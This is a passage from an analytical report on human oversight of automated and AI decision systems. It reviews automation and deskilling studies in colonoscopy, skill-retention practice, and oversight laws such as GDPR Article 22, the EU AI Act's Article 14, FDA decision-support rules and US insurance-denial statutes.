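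Automation reduced participants' awareness of the situation, and those with low awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Participants still noticed the basic facts but understood less of what they meant. The amount of control people had kept made a large difference. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from working through the problem to passively receiving an answer. The laboratory session was too short for anyone to lose a skill, so even a fully competent person can be slow to take over.

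*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a later experiment that varied which parts of a simulated control task the computer performed. People recovered worse from failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. But involving people more did not always help, since performance was worse when the person and the computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* also describes the results of the few systematic studies of how much to automate as somewhat mixed.

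The problem is probably milder for loans than for navigation, since a loan officer can start a new file without knowing the previous one. Taking over the care of a hospital patient whose treatment has changed several times in a week is more like the navigation task.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

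In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared about three months before the AI was introduced with about three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, while doctors got used to the AI. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

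| Procedures | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

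The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier and more tired.

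The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect detection. Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as expected if that rate was partly luck.

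Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the AI had a lower detection rate than before it arrived, whereas randomised trials usually find that such tools raise detection. The difference could be due to chance. If it was not, either the doctors had become worse even with the AI's help, or something unrelated to AI was lowering detection whether or not the AI was in use. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and warn that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors working without it have lost skill by using it on other patients.

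Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a mark on the screen might recover much faster than one who has forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

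### Attempts to replicate it

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis.

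| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. But the study doesn't rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

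Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, and suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. A Japanese study makes this a less convincing explanation for the different results. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. However, three years is long enough for doctors to get better for other reasons, which could hide some harm from the AI.

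Sánchez classifies the Polish result as a "signal" rather than a demonstrated effect. That seems right, and the Norwegian and Japanese results weaken the signal.

### People who learn with AI from the start

Bainbridge's concern about later generations applies to trainees, who may never acquire the skill. The evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging so far. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 procedures each then performed unaided. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%.

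Each group had three doctors, so the gap may only reflect differences between individuals. Before the Norwegian doctors used AI, the six experienced ones had rates from 12% to 37%, so individual differences can easily be larger than five points. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, which could be a good habit they learned from the AI's frequent prompts.

These trainees had still learned the task, performing at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision and handling the camera themselves while the AI pointed out possible growths. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 before the study began. A bank cannot use either result to predict how well an officer would decide cases alone after only ever approving decisions that an AI had already made.

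### Keeping the skill

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly says organisations should require structured practice without AI, but doesn't test this. The Polish doctors worked without AI in 47% of their later procedures. If AI caused their fall in detection, that much practice didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors had a similar arrangement and showed no decline. Neither study included doctors who always had AI, so neither can show how much the unaided work helped.

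At the bank, regular practice would take fairly little staff time. If 25 people each decided 40 applications unaided on one day a month, they would cover 1,000 applications, or about 5% of a month's total. The AI could decide the same cases without the officers seeing its decisions, and the bank could look into any disagreements before sending a letter. That would give the officers feedback and serve as a blind check on the AI. If all 25 practised on the same day, the bank would also find out whether its fallback works.

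Drills can cover situations too rare or dangerous for practice on real cases. In *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills*, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned healthcare staff to practise CPR on a manikin at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 15% of those who practised once a year. Only 26 people completed the monthly schedule, and the manikin gave instant feedback that a loan officer or a diagnostician rarely gets. Still, the result suggests that annual drills may be too infrequent.

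Bainbridge wrote that a simple simulator is enough to teach how a process normally behaves, but that fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Loan officers would only need old files with the AI's answers removed. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of set responses. Staff can also rehearse the stop in a drill. At Knight Capital, a drill might have revealed before the real failure that staff had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system.

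Rotating people between roles is useful only if one of the roles involves deciding cases from scratch. A supervisor who spends a month reviewing the AI's drafts still starts from the AI's answer each time. In the Endsley and Kiris experiment, people who had kept more control coped better when the system failed, which indirectly supports rotating people into unaided work.

Rotation also puts people in front of systems they don't know well. The Citigroup team that didn't pass any of the alerts on had just taken over from the usual desk. If the old and new teams worked together for the first half hour, the newcomers would have time to learn what the system is doing before they had to act. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early for a similar reason.

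## What the law requires of the human in the loop

Laws on human oversight differ in when they treat a decision as automated and in what they expect the person to be able to do, but they rarely require an organisation to prove that the person does it well. A bank could comply with most of these laws without ever finding out how many errors its officers catch. It could still rehearse shutdowns and have its officers practise working without AI, even if no law required it.

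### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

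The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having an officer sign every refusal and saying that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret the article.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

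The CJEU ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. Had it ruled otherwise, neither company would have to explain a refusal properly, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

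The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on the decision, but it is difficult to measure whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score. If a bank's officers agree with the score 98% of the time, they may never open the file, or they may review each case carefully and find that the score is usually right. In Wisconsin, judges' bail decisions matched an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time even when the judges hadn't seen the recommendations. To measure reliance, the bank would have to compare what its officers decide with and without the score.

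The right to human intervention protects only applicants who use it, so a person who accepts a wrong refusal gets no human check. The CJEU held that where national law authorises automated decisions, the safeguards must include measures to minimise the risk of errors. That duty covers the automated process, and a bank could meet it without testing the officer who handles complaints.

The EU may soon relax Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission's proposed amendments would abandon the general ban. The member states' governments have resisted this. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that a compromise text from April kept the ban but clarified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Under that text, a bank with plenty of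 loan officers could still rely on the contract exception.

The Council of the EU settled its negotiating position on October 21, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can start once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

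### The UK and California tests

The UK and California have both tried to define how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated. The UK's attempt is in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced its version of Article 22. California's is in rules its privacy regulator adopted in September 2025.

| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision is automated if | It rests solely on automated processing | It involves no "meaningful human involvement" | The business uses the output to decide without human involvement |
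| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data such as health records | Allowed with notice and, in many cases, a right to opt out |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with amendments pending | In force since February 2026 | Businesses already using such systems must comply by January 1, 2027 |

The UK Act doesn't say exactly what makes involvement meaningful. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

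California's definition is more concrete. The person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. An officer who approves a refusal without opening the payslips fails the second condition. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by a federal law on financial privacy, so much ordinary bank lending will fall outside the rules.

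Both tests would probably count an officer who reads every file as involved, even if the officer's review adds more errors than it removes, as in the earlier example. Neither includes a catch rate or a wrong override rate.

These laws can also leave an applicant worse off if the human check is weak. If the officer's involvement is enough to satisfy the law, the decision no longer counts as automated, and the applicant loses the special rights to contest it or opt out. If the bank had openly automated the decision, the applicant could at least have asked for a person to review it.

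### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both how developers build high-risk systems and how organisations use them. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that help judges interpret facts or apply the law, but generally not a lawyer's drafting tool. The law firm Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the new starting dates that Parliament approved in June for the high-risk rules. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone systems, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by other EU laws, including the one on medical devices.

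Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (paragraph 1). Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (paragraph 2), and it must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context (paragraph 3). The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using it) to carry out, or do both.

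The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, and the fifth adds a rule for identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Supervisor |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Reviewer |
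| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Reviewer |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reviewer; supervisor for past decisions |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Interrupter |
| 14(5) | Have at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities | Reviewer |

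The article therefore covers all three roles, but the duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A bank could reasonably argue that a credit-scoring system doesn't need the kind of instant stop button that EU trading rules require. The article also doesn't specify how many people should share the work, so one officer could end up with every duty in the table except the two-person check.

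In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for making nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. Providers had to design for oversight, but users only had to follow the manual and did not have to train the overseer, give that person authority or prevent fatigue. The draft also expected overseers to "fully understand" the system, which the professors feared could overload them and set them up for blame.

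The final Act addresses part of this criticism. Overseers now need only properly understand the AI system's relevant capacities and limitations. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't set a maximum workload, so a competent, trained and authorised reviewer with four minutes per case can still miss something that takes 14 minutes to find.

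The Act also requires providers to state how accurate the AI is, but nobody has to publish the error rate that remains after human review. Technical standards could fill that gap. In February 2026, the legal scholar Johann Laux said on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface* that the standards for oversight were still missing and that the international one was nowhere near complete.

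Laux described two forms such standards could take. One is a checklist, on which a company could tick the box for instruction after giving its overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad. The other is a test of whether the overseer works as intended, which Laux would prefer but admits is slow and expensive. The Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which reviewers failed to block discriminatory advice even after a warning, is a good reason to test overseers despite the time and expense.

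Human oversight is easier to test against some of the Act's aims than others. A bank can deliberately insert misread incomes and count how many its officers find. Crootof and colleagues doubt that anyone could similarly verify that an overseer protects fundamental rights, because people disagree about what counts as fair or discriminatory.

### Software that a clinician can review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

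The software has to meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, so an AI that reads head scans remains a medical device even if it explains its results well. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline. Its advice must go to a health professional, not the patient. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, and the developer must not intend them to rely primarily on the advice.

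The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it works and how they validated it. Software for emergencies is unlikely to qualify, because the clinician has no time to review anything. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate. The previous version treated a single specific recommendation as a reason to regulate.

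The exemption depends on what clinicians can review, but a developer doesn't have to show that they do review it or that they find the errors. The Pakistani trial showed that wrong advice can mislead even doctors who have training in AI and references to check it against. A system can therefore be exempt from a regulator's check because of a human check that works poorly.

The condition is still useful, since it encourages developers to show their evidence, and fully regulating every electronic guideline would cost a lot for little benefit. But the case for the exemption is weaker for a language model with hard-to-spot errors than for software that looks up a dose in a table.

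### Who decides an insurance denial

US health insurers often refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary, and many states require a doctor to make that judgement. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had signed off such denials in batches without opening patients' files. A system called PxDx compared each procedure with the diagnosis and flagged mismatches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

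All 300,000 reviews would take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and 20,000 hours at the four minutes that court attorneys in Los Angeles have for a default judgment.

Cigna disputed the account. It said that PxDx only matches codes for routine, low-cost procedures, doesn't use AI, and helps doctors get paid faster. It also said that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. Patients could still receive the bill, however. Some sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed.

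In its reply, the company partly defends automation. If a plan never covers a test for a given diagnosis, having a doctor read the whole file won't change the answer, and matching codes may be the most sensible way to decide. But whether a particular patient needed a test can depend on facts that the codes leave out. If the allegations are right, the doctors signed as though someone had made that judgement when nobody had.

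States have since passed laws about automated denials. California's, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant field to deny care as medically unnecessary. It covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by claiming its system isn't AI. But Cigna's doctors were licensed too, and an insurer could argue that a doctor who signs a batch has made each decision in it.

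Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, addresses that argument more directly. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. This would prohibit what ProPublica described, but it would be harder to enforce against a doctor who opens each file for 30 seconds and always agrees with the software.

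Neither law requires insurers to measure how often their doctors catch a wrong denial. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, as many large US employers do.

### Purposes other than accuracy

A law may require a human in the loop for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. Crootof and colleagues identify nine purposes and argue that lawmakers seldom say which they have in mind. The table applies these purposes to the bank.

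| Purpose | What the loan officer does | What the officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes errors, bias and decisions that don't fit unusual cases | Evidence, and the power to change the result |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the AI when it fails | The skill to do so, and a fallback |
| Justification | Gives the applicant reasons | Insight into how the AI reached its answer |
| Dignity | Treats the applicant as a person instead of a data record | At least the time to listen |
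| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Power, information, judgement and time |
| Standing in | Shows that the bank has done something about the risks | Only to be present |
| Friction | Slows the system down | Permission to be slow |
| Keeping a job | Remains employed | Only to be present |
| Interface | Enters information and explains results | Familiarity with the system |

The same officer can serve several purposes, and those purposes can conflict. An officer needs the power to change a result to correct errors, but not to give reasons. Someone hired to slow the system down will disappoint a manager who wants quick corrections. Professionals who mainly want to keep their jobs may also say they are needed to correct errors, which can hide a cheaper solution, such as a more accurate AI.

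Dignity is the most difficult purpose to assess. The strong form of the argument is that letting a machine make an important decision about a person treats that person as an object, however accurate the machine is. The law professor Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues quote, dismisses this as "neo-Luddite". A weaker form is that people should be able to explain their circumstances to someone who can respond. This seems easier to defend, but it also demands more of the human reviewer, because an officer who presses a button without reading the file gives the applicant no chance to be heard.

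If the bank keeps the officer out of respect for all its applicants, it should be able to explain why that respect justifies eight more wrong decisions per 1,000. It might do better to automate the decision and offer every refused applicant a conversation with an officer who can reverse it.

Human oversight can also make an AI system look more legitimate than it is. Laux points out that people trust a system more when they hear that a human oversees it. That added trust is misplaced if the overseer catches few errors.

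### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but this person protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

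Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS *John S. McCain*, a US Navy destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this switched off safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that two helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, though the captain later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. The Navy then committed almost half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

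Doctors can face a similar problem with NarxCare, a score that many US states use to flag patients who may misuse opioids. Its developer insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's judgement, and doctors have the authority to override it. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks prosecution if something goes wrong, and so has a strong personal reason not to override the score.

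Crootof and colleagues accept that a person with the power, information, judgement and time to decide can fairly take responsibility, so the nearest person is not always a scapegoat. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, could have looked up the invented cases in minutes. Regulators can also hold the organisation responsible, as they did when they fined Citigroup after its trader's mistake. Elish's argument is most convincing where an organisation gives someone responsibility without the means to exercise it, as when a bank asks an officer to catch errors but gives them only a risk score.

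The policy scholar Ben Green (2022) studied 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that requiring it anyway legitimises faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their underlying problems. An agency can then keep a system it should have abandoned, on the grounds that a person checks the results.

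One reply is that a human check can still prevent a lot of harm. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

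That comparison probably exaggerates what the reviewers achieved. If both groups of cases had started with 93 false accusations in every 100, reviewers would have had to dismiss about 87 of the 93 (94%), and none of the seven true ones, to bring the false share down to 44%. Few experiments have found people who do nearly as well, so the cases that people reviewed were probably stronger from the start. Even with a reviewer, more than two in five accusations were false, which supports Green's point that such a system needed more than a human check.

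Another reply is that removing the requirement wouldn't necessarily remove the bad system. Robodebt's officials took people out of the process and sent debt notices faster. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

Crootof and colleagues also recommend that regulators look beyond the individual overseer and treat the person, the software and the organisation as one system, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors. Regulators would set requirements for training, workload and the handover of control. The paper suggests lighter scrutiny for companies that say clearly what their overseer is for, though these companies would still need evidence that the overseer can do the job. Under Green's rule, Michigan would have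 had to produce that evidence before sending its first accusation.
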